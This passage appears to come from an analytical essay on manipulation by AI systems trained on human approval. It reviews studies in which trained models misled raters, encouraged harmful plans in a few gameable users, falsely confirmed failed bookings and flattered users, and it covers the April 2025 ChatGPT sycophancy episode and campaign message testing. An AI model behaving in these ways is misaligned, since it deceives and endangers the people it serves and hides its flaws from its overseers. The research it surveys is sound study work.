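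*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is a clearer case of training that produces false statements, though its audience was simulated. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on three tasks: selling products, winning votes for political candidates and getting engagement on social media. For each real product description, candidate biography or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 fictional people, who commented on both messages and chose one. Training on these choices is closer to training on users' approval than to training on measured changes of opinion.

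One training method reinforced whichever message the majority chose. The other, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had trained and untrained models compete for the same simulated audience, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean that neither was better. With text feedback, Llama won about 56 percent of sales contests and 55 percent of elections. Qwen won about 58 percent of social media contests but barely more than half of the sales contests.

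GPT-4o checked each message against its source for problems. The next table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Task and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
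| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encourages harmful behavior | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The invented details are often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description named no material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the news story gave the toll as at least 78. The models invented these details even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

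El and Zou present the results as percentage increases, which makes them look larger. Qwen's disinformation on social media did rise substantially, by 189 percent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. But Llama's misrepresentations in sales rose by only 14 percent, from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27, while its win rate rose by six percentage points. Four extra misleading pitches can't account for that gain, so the audience must have preferred Llama's pitches mostly for other reasons.

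Some pairs of figures in the abstract also come from different models. One pair is a 4.9 percent gain in votes and a 22.3 percent increase in disinformation, but the gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, and the increase came from Qwen trained with the other method. This mismatch matters little, because the same Llama model also produced 26 percent more disinformation.

Llama's social media posts were an exception, becoming more engaging and less false with every training method the researchers used. The same kind of reward increased disinformation from Qwen but reduced it from Llama. One would expect this if the direction of the change depends on what a model writes before training, since Llama started with almost five times as much disinformation as Qwen.

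The effects on harmful content also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again, by 19 and 18 percent on average across models and methods. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

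Populist rhetoric differs from the other problems because it need not be false. El and Zou count it as a harm because it often oversimplifies, undermines trust in institutions and divides people into "us" and "them". They add that a model isn't acting in line with truthfulness or democratic well-being when it adopts such rhetoric simply because it wins approval. This second objection is about how the model came to use the rhetoric, since a candidate who sincerely thinks her opponents are attacking the Constitution could use the same words.

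The simulated customers read only the sales pitches, so they couldn't know that the silicone detail was invented. An appealing detail could win them over whether or not it was true. In the formal models, selection reduces the value of evidence most in this situation. El and Zou point out that real users have other sources of information and might penalize invented claims, as an opponent could in debate training. In their test with people, participants saw pairs of product descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), almost exactly as often as the simulated audience had. The gain therefore carried over to people, at least for one model and one task, but the test didn't examine whether people would have rejected the misleading pitches if they could have checked them.

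### Whether people can tell when the model is wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on that point. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options and one correct answer. Then they discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each and answered again. Depending on the condition, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a position but did not train it to persuade, so its messages were not optimized for persuasive effect.

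Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on an adviser that was always right, accepting its advice 67 percent of the time, and to distrust one that was always wrong, accepting its advice 21 percent. Without that feedback, participants accepted the unhelpful model's advice 48 percent of the time and the helpful model's 38 percent. Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive without feedback.

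They also looked for a truth advantage, meaning that it is easier to argue someone into a true answer than a false one. Earlier studies had found one, but here it appeared only when participants were already confident in their own answer. If this is typical, a reward based on how people respond won't discourage falsehood much on questions they know little about, even though the audience is human.

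But Jones and colleagues chose their questions to be hard. In a trial run, people got 47 percent of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Patients know much more about their own working hours than about physics puzzles, and they find out whether the Mill Road clinic is open when they get there. They may never find out whether a claim about how well the flu vaccine works is true, and the same goes for most claims about politics, so the result is more relevant to messages that make claims like these.

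### Flattery and other manipulative cues

Persuasion can go wrong without false claims. Of the strategies Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was most associated with success. People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking things through, were best able to resist.

A compliment in a conversation about probability is not a reason to change an answer. If compliments still cause people to change their answers, they are the kind of influence that is a concern under the formula for selection. A reward model trained on these conversations would probably learn to favor compliments, and neither fact-checking nor Hackenburg's count of claims would detect them.

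The experiments don't establish that flattery causes persuasion, though, because the researchers assigned the position the model argued for, not how much it praised people. The model may compliment people more when they are already starting to agree ("Exactly, great point!"), so the praise could be a result of persuasion. Testing this would require varying the flattery at random while keeping the arguments the same.

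Google DeepMind's evaluation comes closest to measuring manipulation itself. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in conversations of at least five turns. In one condition, they gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues to reach it. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without telling it to use such cues, and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group flipped over information cards, which also favored one side. Participants rated their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after, and then could commit to an action in principle and commit money.

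The model produced manipulative behavior when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behavior, though results differed by topic and country. But the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed, so developers can't predict a model's influence before release by counting cues in its output. Akbulut and colleagues thought a strong link might make this possible.

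This evidence has several limits. Counting cues gives a mild compliment the same weight as a well-aimed threat, and a model might use more cues on people who resist, which would hide a real effect. The measure of influence doesn't separate belief changes caused by ordinary arguments from those caused by manipulation, which is why the researchers call it persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy. They also couldn't ethically expose anyone to serious harm, and people might respond differently when more is at stake than a small commitment in a study.

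Most importantly, nobody selected Gemini's replies in these conversations for their persuasive effect. The instructions determined whether it tried to manipulate, so the study shows what effects the cues have, not whether optimization would produce them. Counting the same cues in Llama's replies with and without Hackenburg's reward model, on the same issues and with human participants, would test this. It would also show what contributed to the two points of persuasion that the extra facts don't seem to explain.

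## Assistants trained on human approval

Developers train general-purpose assistants partly on approval, such as an annotator's choice of the better of two replies or a user's click on the thumbs-up button. Unlike the researchers in the persuasion experiments, they rarely train an assistant on how far it shifts opinions. Nobody is trying to influence the rater, but reading a reply can change what she thinks before she rates it.

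### How approval can reward changing the rater's mind

Suppose a patient asks an assistant whether this year's flu vaccine works better than last year's, and annotators rate the possible answers.

1. An annotator can't see directly whether an answer is correct, so she forms an opinion from the text and whatever she has time to check.
2. Her rating records that opinion.
3. Her opinion improves if the answer gets better. It also improves if the answer is no better but makes her think more highly of it, for example by citing a study that doesn't exist.
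4. Training makes whatever raised the ratings more common, and the ratings don't show whether the answers improved or only her opinion of them did.
5. If the model can't find out the right answer, or annotators have no time to check, impressing them is the easier way to a higher reward.

None of this requires the model or the developer to intend it. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct, $a$ the chance that an annotator approves a correct answer and $f$ the chance that she approves a wrong one. The approval rate is then

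$$A = pa + (1-p)f$$

If annotators approve 90 percent of a model's correct answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, they will approve 65 percent of its answers when it is right half the time. Approval rises to 70 percent if the model learns to be right 60 percent of the time. It also rises to 70 percent if the model is still right only half the time but its wrong answers become convincing enough that annotators approve half of them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that something like this may be why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong.

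Training on approval can also reward an assistant for leaving people's beliefs unchanged. If a patient is sure that flu shots cause flu, an assistant trained on whether patients come in for their shots would have to argue with him, whereas one trained on his ratings may score higher by agreeing. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning telling people what they want to hear. By Tarsney's standard, it is deceptive if it makes the patient more confident in a belief he would give up after seeing the evidence.

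### Raters who approved wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find this effect in real raters. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training models on people's preferences. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a small coding model wrote a program. People then judged each model's output from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced it. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

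The researchers tried two rewards for the stories. One imitated earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table gives the results.

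| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

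Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Guessing on the stories would be wrong half the time, so the raters did worse than guessing after the model was trained on the first reward. They were still trying, and on the programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, 558 seconds against 540.

Both versions of the story model made up evidence, but raters found the trained model's evidence more convincing, while the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model also argued for one answer throughout, whereas the original sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, wrong programs often passed all the tests that raters wrote, and they were harder to read, so raters relied more on those tests. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and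 misled people far less often.

Later work weakened this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the training process had cut the stories to 482 tokens, or word pieces, when the average story has about 5,000. In most cases the model had no way to determine the right answer. Their fuller account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, adds that the reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. When they reran the training, the model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, apparently because it had learned to pick a side and argue for it.

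The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with a model that could read longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again, accuracy fell a lot, but it still didn't decline as the reward rose. The change of model or the added reasoning must therefore have mattered as well as the cut stories. The critics didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, although they found that the training had also cut off about 30 percent of the programming problems.

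Wen's team replied that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that a reward model without the story is realistic because people with little time can't check long texts either. That accurately describes some rating work. Their human results still show that people approve more wrong answers when neither the model nor its reward model has access to the facts. The results are much weaker evidence about assistants whose developers avoid that situation, and Chandna and colleagues think the measured effects are probably much larger than ordinary training would produce. The critics don't dispute that optimizing for feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They regard optimizing for users' approval as a different and better-documented problem than optimizing for the approval of paid annotators.

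### What a model did with two users in a hundred

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues, who include one of the critics, started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. They had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, in four kinds of conversation. They collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, trained the model on these ratings, and repeated the process until satisfaction stopped rising.

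| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes being encouraged | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim that the booking worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Isn't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
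| Politics | Asks a question that gives away a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The model rarely gave harmful replies before training, except in some of the advice conversations, but it began giving them within a few rounds of training. The therapy and politics settings reward telling people what they want to hear, and the advice setting also rewards changing what they do. When booking appointments, an assistant that can't reach a clinic's system will get better ratings, for a day or so, if it confirms the appointment anyway.

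In the therapy setting, the researchers also tried a more realistic mix of simulated users. Most rated good advice highly, and only a small share, the "gameable" users, gave a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement. Even when gameable users made up just 2 percent of the mix, the model learned to recognize them from the background information it had on each user. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the background information didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

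Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, making up as much as 75 percent of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. The second used GPT-4o-mini to screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Screening often helped, but none of the versions they tried (a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale, and one that trained the model against the rejected replies) was clearly best. In the booking setting, screening stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of the trip with remarks about the weather at their destination.

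That result shows a risk of relying on vetted pools, because a screener removes only what it can detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the screener detected much of the harm, but the model still became harmful from borderline conversations that the screener had passed.

The standard tests also mostly did not detect the problem. The trained model often scored the same as the original model even when all users were gameable, and the differences disappeared in the therapy setting when 2 percent of users were gameable.

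The researchers set the simulated users' preferences, so the study can't show how many real people reward an assistant for encouraging them to take drugs. They also call the advice setting unrealistic, because its users are glad they tried the harmful thing. The study does show what this kind of training leads to if such people exist, and that a small number of them is enough to cause it. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training.

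### ChatGPT in April 2025

A similar problem reached real users on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the updated assistant praised almost any idea uncritically, including impractical and harmful ones. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

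OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and started returning to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back before paying users.

In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on May 2. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

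User approval helped to train the model and then influenced the decision to launch it. OpenAI runs A/B tests in which a small number of users try a new model, and it looks at their ratings, their choices between replies and how much they use it. The users who tried this version liked it. It also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

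The case is only suggestive evidence about the effects of training. OpenAI published no measurements of the model before and after, made several changes at once, and hedged its account with phrases such as "may have played a part", so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the new reward. Still, the episode shows that a leading developer's checks could let a sycophantic model reach the public when the people who tried it were pleased.

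OpenAI promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch, to test for sycophancy, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, though giving it more weight should discourage flattery that people regret within a week. Carroll and colleagues had warned about a similar change to video and social media recommendation systems, which companies considered partly to reduce clickbait. A system optimized for satisfaction over months has more opportunities to change the person whose satisfaction is being measured, and the changes are harder to notice.

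### Persuasion in everyday conversations

Assistants also use persuasive language when nobody asks them to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, April 2026) audited five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers turned 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into opening questions and simulated 6,000 conversations with users who responded in 15 styles. A language model then marked which of 40 persuasive techniques appeared in the replies.

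All but three of the models' 7,657 replies used at least one persuasion technique. Logical appeals appeared in 69 percent and framing, or presenting something from a chosen angle, in 34 percent. Among 372 highly rated human comments on the same posts, 63 percent used a technique and 23 percent used a logical appeal. People relied more on negative emotion and personal stories than the models did. In conversations about mental health, 53 percent of the models' replies offered encouragement, compared with 20 percent overall.

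The headline figure is weak evidence of manipulation because it counts logical appeals, such as an assistant's explanation of why flu is riskier for people with asthma, like any other technique. Poungpeth and colleagues note that finding a technique in a reply doesn't mean the reply persuaded anyone. The audit also can't show that approval training caused the pattern, because it has no version of the models from before that training. The researchers think training plays a part, since models from different developers behaved differently. Qwen3, for example, affirmed users more and appealed more to positive emotions.

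Even the human comments in the comparison were selected for approval, because the researchers took the Reddit comments with the most upvotes. They therefore compared what Reddit users reward with what developers reward, and the Reddit comments used more negative emotion.

In a second condition, the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible. Framing became 18 percentage points more common, while replies that invited the user to reflect fell by almost as much, to 4 percent. The models' everyday style therefore differs from their style when persuasion is the goal, though the two share much of the same material.

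### One correct reply

Suppose a patient asks an assistant whether the Mill Road clinic is open after work, and it replies, "Yes, until 8 pm, and you don't need an appointment." The reply is true and useful, and it comes from a model trained on human approval.

On Klenk's indifference account, a text from a model trained only on attendance figures is manipulative. If users' ratings had been the only reward, the reply would be manipulative too, and so would every other reply from the model.

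Few real assistants learn from ratings alone. OpenAI's listed criteria include whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its rules, as well as whether users like it. If the requirement that answers be correct and helpful is strong enough to override what users like, it works like the clinic's rule against shaming texts, and the model's output need not count as manipulative on this account. It also matters who rates the answers. An annotator instructed to reward correct, well-supported answers is trying to track reasons, even if she sometimes fails, whereas a user may click a thumbs-up for any reason.

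This defense implies that, if the April update tipped the balance toward what users liked, the reply about opening hours could have been acceptable on April 23, manipulative on April 26 and acceptable again by the end of the month, with the same wording throughout. People who find this absurd will side with the identical-message objection. A process-based critic can correctly answer that the assistant had become a worse adviser that week and that patients had less reason to rely on it. But, as with the mechanic's remark about worn brakes, a bad policy doesn't make a correct reply manipulative.

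The therapy experiment is a sharper test because the trained model gives appropriate advice to 98 percent of its users. On a strict process-based account, every user has received manipulative messages, since the same rule, "say what this person will approve", produced both the good advice and the encouragement to take drugs. On a message-based account, only the remaining 2 percent have. The strict account correctly focuses on the training, but an auditor can't use it to identify which conversations to worry about.

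Pepp and colleagues' mixed account allows that distinction even within one reply. Suppose the assistant writes, "What a brilliant question! Yes, until 8 pm." It gives the opening hours because they help people who want to know them. It may include the compliment because users gave compliments a thumbs-up even when their questions were ordinary. In that case, only the compliment could count as manipulation, and it would be a trivial instance.

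### Definitions that look at what training rewards

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, offer a definition made for language models, which also avoids condemning everything. A system's message is manipulative if a person registers something from the system and responds in a way that meets two conditions:

1. The response benefits the system.
2. The response happens because the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation, gave the person a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or put the person under pressure by threatening a cost.

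Benefit here has a technical meaning, such as a higher reward under the training objective, so the definition requires no feelings or intentions. Kenton and colleagues include this condition to separate manipulation from mistakes. A model that misleads people in ways that never earn it reward is making errors, which are too varied for one remedy. If misleading people does earn it reward, a developer can change what the training rewards.

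The reply about opening hours earns approval without bypassing the user's reasoning, so it isn't manipulative. Encouraging a user to take drugs, which also earns a thumbs-up, probably is manipulative. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition is broad enough to include jokes and sad stories, but they would rather flag harmless cases than miss harmful ones.

Carroll and colleagues agree that incentives matter but doubt that manipulation can be defined in terms of them. They say that a system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior increases its reward during training. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never do so, because it had too little data or training to discover how. It may also manipulate without an incentive. Language models learn from internet text, which contains plenty of flattery and guilt-tripping, and they can imitate these before anybody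 rewards them for it. It isn't obvious that such imitation benefits the system, as Kenton's definition requires, but an imitated guilt trip can upset a patient just as much.

Their other objection is that some systems are meant to influence people. A program that chooses the order of a pupil's math exercises has an incentive to change what the pupil believes, and would be useless without it. If every incentive to influence people were an incentive to manipulate them, teaching would count as manipulation.

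Carroll and colleagues consider three further ingredients of manipulation, each with its own problems: intent, covertness and harm. A system has intent, in their sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves its goal. Williams and colleagues let their trained model write out its reasoning in private and found it willing to manipulate gameable users, nearly always for the users' own supposed good. But such reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's replies. Covertness requires specifying what the user must be unaware of, a difficulty that Klenk raises for accounts of manipulation as hidden influence. Harm requires judging which changes in people are bad, which is difficult even for flu shots and more so for politics.

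### The rules that developers publish

Developers' public rules for their models cover conduct more than rewards. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The versions published in 2025 forbid the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selectively emphasizing some viewpoints. They also direct the assistant not to flatter users or always agree with them.

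In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic suggests that one warning sign is Claude trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, or that would upset them if they found out. This is close to Breakey's sunlight test for persuaders who leave out information.

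Most of these rules would suit a message-based account, because a reader can often check a reply for flattery, false claims or irrelevant emotional appeals without knowing how the developer produced it. The rule against steering and Anthropic's warning sign also concern aims, which is a process-based element. Neither set of rules treats a good answer as manipulative merely because the model learned to give it from human approval. Kenton and colleagues start earlier in the process, with what the training rewards.

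The April update shows why both levels matter. According to OpenAI, its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic model. The rule was clear, but the new reward encouraged sycophancy, and no test before launch checked whether the model followed the rule. OpenAI concluded that it also needed strong tests of whether its models met its stated goals.

### Manipulative techniques under the EU AI Act

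European law has to deal with the same question of who, if anyone, must intend the manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain AI systems from the market and from use. The ban has four parts:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
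3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban appears to cover systems that picked up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The word "purposefully" could suggest otherwise, but under the rest of the sentence an effect is enough. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, adds that the provider need not have intended significant harm. It makes an exception for distortions that come from outside the system and beyond the provider's control. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can fall under the ban if it learned manipulation from training data full of examples, or because manipulative replies were a way to game reinforcement learning from human feedback. The guidelines show how the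 Commission reads the provision, but they don't bind courts.

Learned manipulation is therefore not exempt from the ban, but the other conditions exclude most of what approval training has produced so far. Agreeing with a user's politics flatters him without necessarily changing any decision. A false booking confirmation is deceptive and affects what the traveler does next, but a missed trip is probably not significant harm in most cases. In the therapy setting, the harm could be grave, but the users already wanted to take the drug, and a lawyer would have to show that they wouldn't have taken it without the encouragement. The advice setting fits the ban best because the users are undecided, the model leaves out the dangers, and more users go ahead.

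The Act would not treat the reply about opening hours as manipulative, however the assistant was trained, because the reply impairs nobody's ability to decide. The Act's test is the technique and its consequences, so a record of what the developer rewarded would serve mainly as evidence. Regulators may need that evidence. Williams and colleagues point out that a search for this kind of targeting has to use conversations like those in the training data, which only the developer has. A regulator who tests the finished model with general questions may see only cases where it treats users well.

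## Message testing in election campaigns and advertising

Election campaigns and online publishers were choosing messages by measured effect years before anyone trained a chatbot to do it, and some of their test results are now public. People wrote the tested messages for voters, donors and readers.

### How a campaign runs a test

In December 2007, Barack Obama's campaign for the Democratic nomination tested the page that greeted visitors to its website. *Obama's $60 million dollar experiment* (Siroker, 2010) describes the test, which Siroker ran as the campaign's director of analytics. The campaign tried four buttons and six pictures or videos, which made 24 combinations. Software showed each of 310,382 visitors one combination at random and recorded whether the visitor joined the mailing list. The original page signed up 8.26 percent of its visitors. The best combination, a photograph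 of the Obama family with a button that read "Learn more", signed up 11.6 percent.

That lead was too large to be luck. With 13,000 visitors per version, a measured rate of around 10 percent is typically off by about a quarter of a point, so the luckiest of 24 equally good pages would beat the average by roughly half a point. The test was still too small for finer comparisons. The campaign would have needed about 18,000 visitors per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 8.3 to 9.1 percent.

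The $60 million in Siroker's title is much less certain, because it depends on the improvement lasting for the rest of the campaign and on the 2.88 million extra subscribers giving as much as everyone else, $21 each. People who signed up only because of a better picture may have given less. Siroker also went on to found Optimizely, which sells testing software.

For the 2012 election, Barack Obama's campaign tested its fundraising emails on a larger scale. According to the trade publication Econsultancy, a typical test had four drafts with three subject lines each. The team sent them to 15 to 20 percent of a list of about 15 million people, or around 200,000 people per version, and compared how much money each version raised. In one test of subject lines, the best would have raised $2.5 million and the worst less than $500,000. Mitt Romney's campaign also ran hundreds of tests, according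 to Optimizely's *This Team Has Data, Not Opinions*.

Television ads are harder to test because a campaign can't easily show different ads to randomly chosen voters. Many campaigns instead pay a firm to run the trial as an online survey. Some respondents watch one of the campaign's ads, others watch a public service announcement on a topic such as smoking, and then all of them say how likely they are to vote for the candidate.

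### What the best advertisement gains

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 146 of these survey trials, which the firm Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The trials covered 617 video ads and about 500,000 respondents. The dataset includes every trial of this kind from the firm, so campaigns could not withhold unfavorable results. The table gives the ads' effects on vote choice, measured on a 0-to-100 scale right after viewing. The spread is the standard deviation of the ads' effects after removing sampling noise. The 2018 figure includes a correction from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

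| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Spread between ads |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The standard deviation of the ads' effects is about half the average effect, so an ad one standard deviation above average persuades about 50 percent more people than a typical ad. A campaign that tested five ads without error could expect the winner to be about 60 percent better than average, according to the formula for best-of-n search. Real tests gain less because they can pick the wrong winner. Each ad in these tests had only about 350 to 720 respondents, and the ads differed by fractions of a point.

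Hewitt and colleagues ran simulations that allow for this error. They assumed untested advertising buys one vote per $200, making an ad costs $15,000, and each survey respondent costs $2.50. A campaign with $1 million should then spend about a tenth of it on testing and would gain about 1,600 votes on top of the 5,000 it could otherwise expect. With $5 million, the gain is about 15,200 votes on top of 25,000. Five times the budget brings almost ten times the gain from testing, which they find troubling for democracy. Their worry is about unequal resources, and it would remain even if every ad argued honestly.

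An ad's effect in the field is roughly a hundred times smaller than in a survey. Hewitt and colleagues' simulations depend on the untested assumption that the differences between ads shrink in the same proportion. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, the ads that do best in the first minute also fade fastest.

Campaigns can't get the same benefit from experienced staff as from testing messages. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 written messages on 21 issues, then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict them. Both groups did barely better than chance, and neither long experience nor expertise on the issue improved predictions. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91 percent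 of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

Message testing matters for accounts of manipulation that look at the sender's attitude. A consultant who adds a frightening line because he thinks fear works, and doesn't care whether the fear is reasonable, has the attitude that Klenk criticizes. But his guess about what works is little better than chance. With testing, a campaign with the same attitude can find the line that does move people.

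### Whether tests favor fear, outrage or urgency

If choosing ads for the votes they win reliably favored outrage, angry ads should do better in one election after another. Research assistants rated the Swayable ads for anger, enthusiasm, negative or positive tone, use of facts, type of speaker and many other features. Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether each feature went with stronger effects in every set of elections for which they tested it. Only one of 39 comparisons showed a consistent link. "Pushy" ads, which tell viewers aggressively and explicitly what to think or do, had larger effects on the candidate's favorability in both sets of 2020 elections, but they didn't reliably win more votes. The researchers did not test this feature on the 2018 ads, and the raters disagreed a lot about which ads were pushy.

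By the earlier formula, selection makes messages angrier only if angrier messages tend to score higher, and in these elections that relationship kept changing. A campaign's tests might therefore favor angrier ads one year and calmer ones the next. This is a limited defense of testing, because the researchers rated anger but not fear, they saw only ads that left-leaning campaigns had already chosen to produce, and a feature that works in one election can still do damage there.

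The news site Upworthy measured persuasion differently, by clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) presents the results of 32,487 experiments from 2013 to 2015, in which the site randomly showed readers different headlines or images for the same story. Editors watched the results come in, stopped each test when they felt they had enough data, and usually published the winner. A fault in the randomization may have affected 22 percent of the tests, but when the researchers rechecked six published studies with their authors, no finding changed materially.

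*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used 12,448 of these experiments to find out which words attract readers. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1 percent. Since only about 1.4 percent of readers clicked, one negative word brought in roughly one more reader in 3,000. Words of sadness raised clicks, words of fear lowered them, and words of anger had no clear effect, a pattern the researchers had not predicted. Some mixtures of emotions, including outrage, were associated with more clicks, but only in an exploratory analysis. Moral words, which earlier research had linked to wider sharing on social media, reduced clicks.

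This record shows a general preference for bad news, but not for fear and outrage. It somewhat supports the idea that tests reward clarity, since complicated wording did slightly worse. But a headline can be simple without being informative. One experiment tested headlines for a piece in which a little girl answers questions about cartoon children. "I Knew Which One She's [sic] Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" drew 1.10 percent of readers, while a headline that called her remarks about the cartoons troubling drew 0.66 percent. The winning headline doesn't mention the cartoons, the girl's age or what she was choosing between.

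Click counts can favor headlines that hold back the point of a story, because a reader who learns it from the headline has less reason to click. A clinic that counts attendance has the opposite incentive, because patients who don't know the opening hours can't come. Upworthy's style also became less effective, as later headlines drew fewer clicks than early ones. In 2015 the site's co-founder Peter Koechley apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year".

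The 2012 Obama campaign judged its fundraising emails by how much money they raised. Some drafts stressed deadlines and others were personal pleas from Obama, but the most consistently successful subject line was "Hey", and mild swearing also worked. "Hey" neither frightens nor informs the reader. It may have worked because it looks like a note from a friend, which would be a small deception, though few recipients believed it once they had opened the email.

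Urgent appeals are not always manipulative. ProPublica's *I will be outspent* (2012) reproduces an email in which Obama warned that, on current trends, he would be the first modern president to be outspent in a re-election campaign. If the forecast was fair, it gave supporters a relevant reason to donate soon. An invented deadline would not, and counting donations can't distinguish the two kinds of appeal.

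### Testing words, topics and positions

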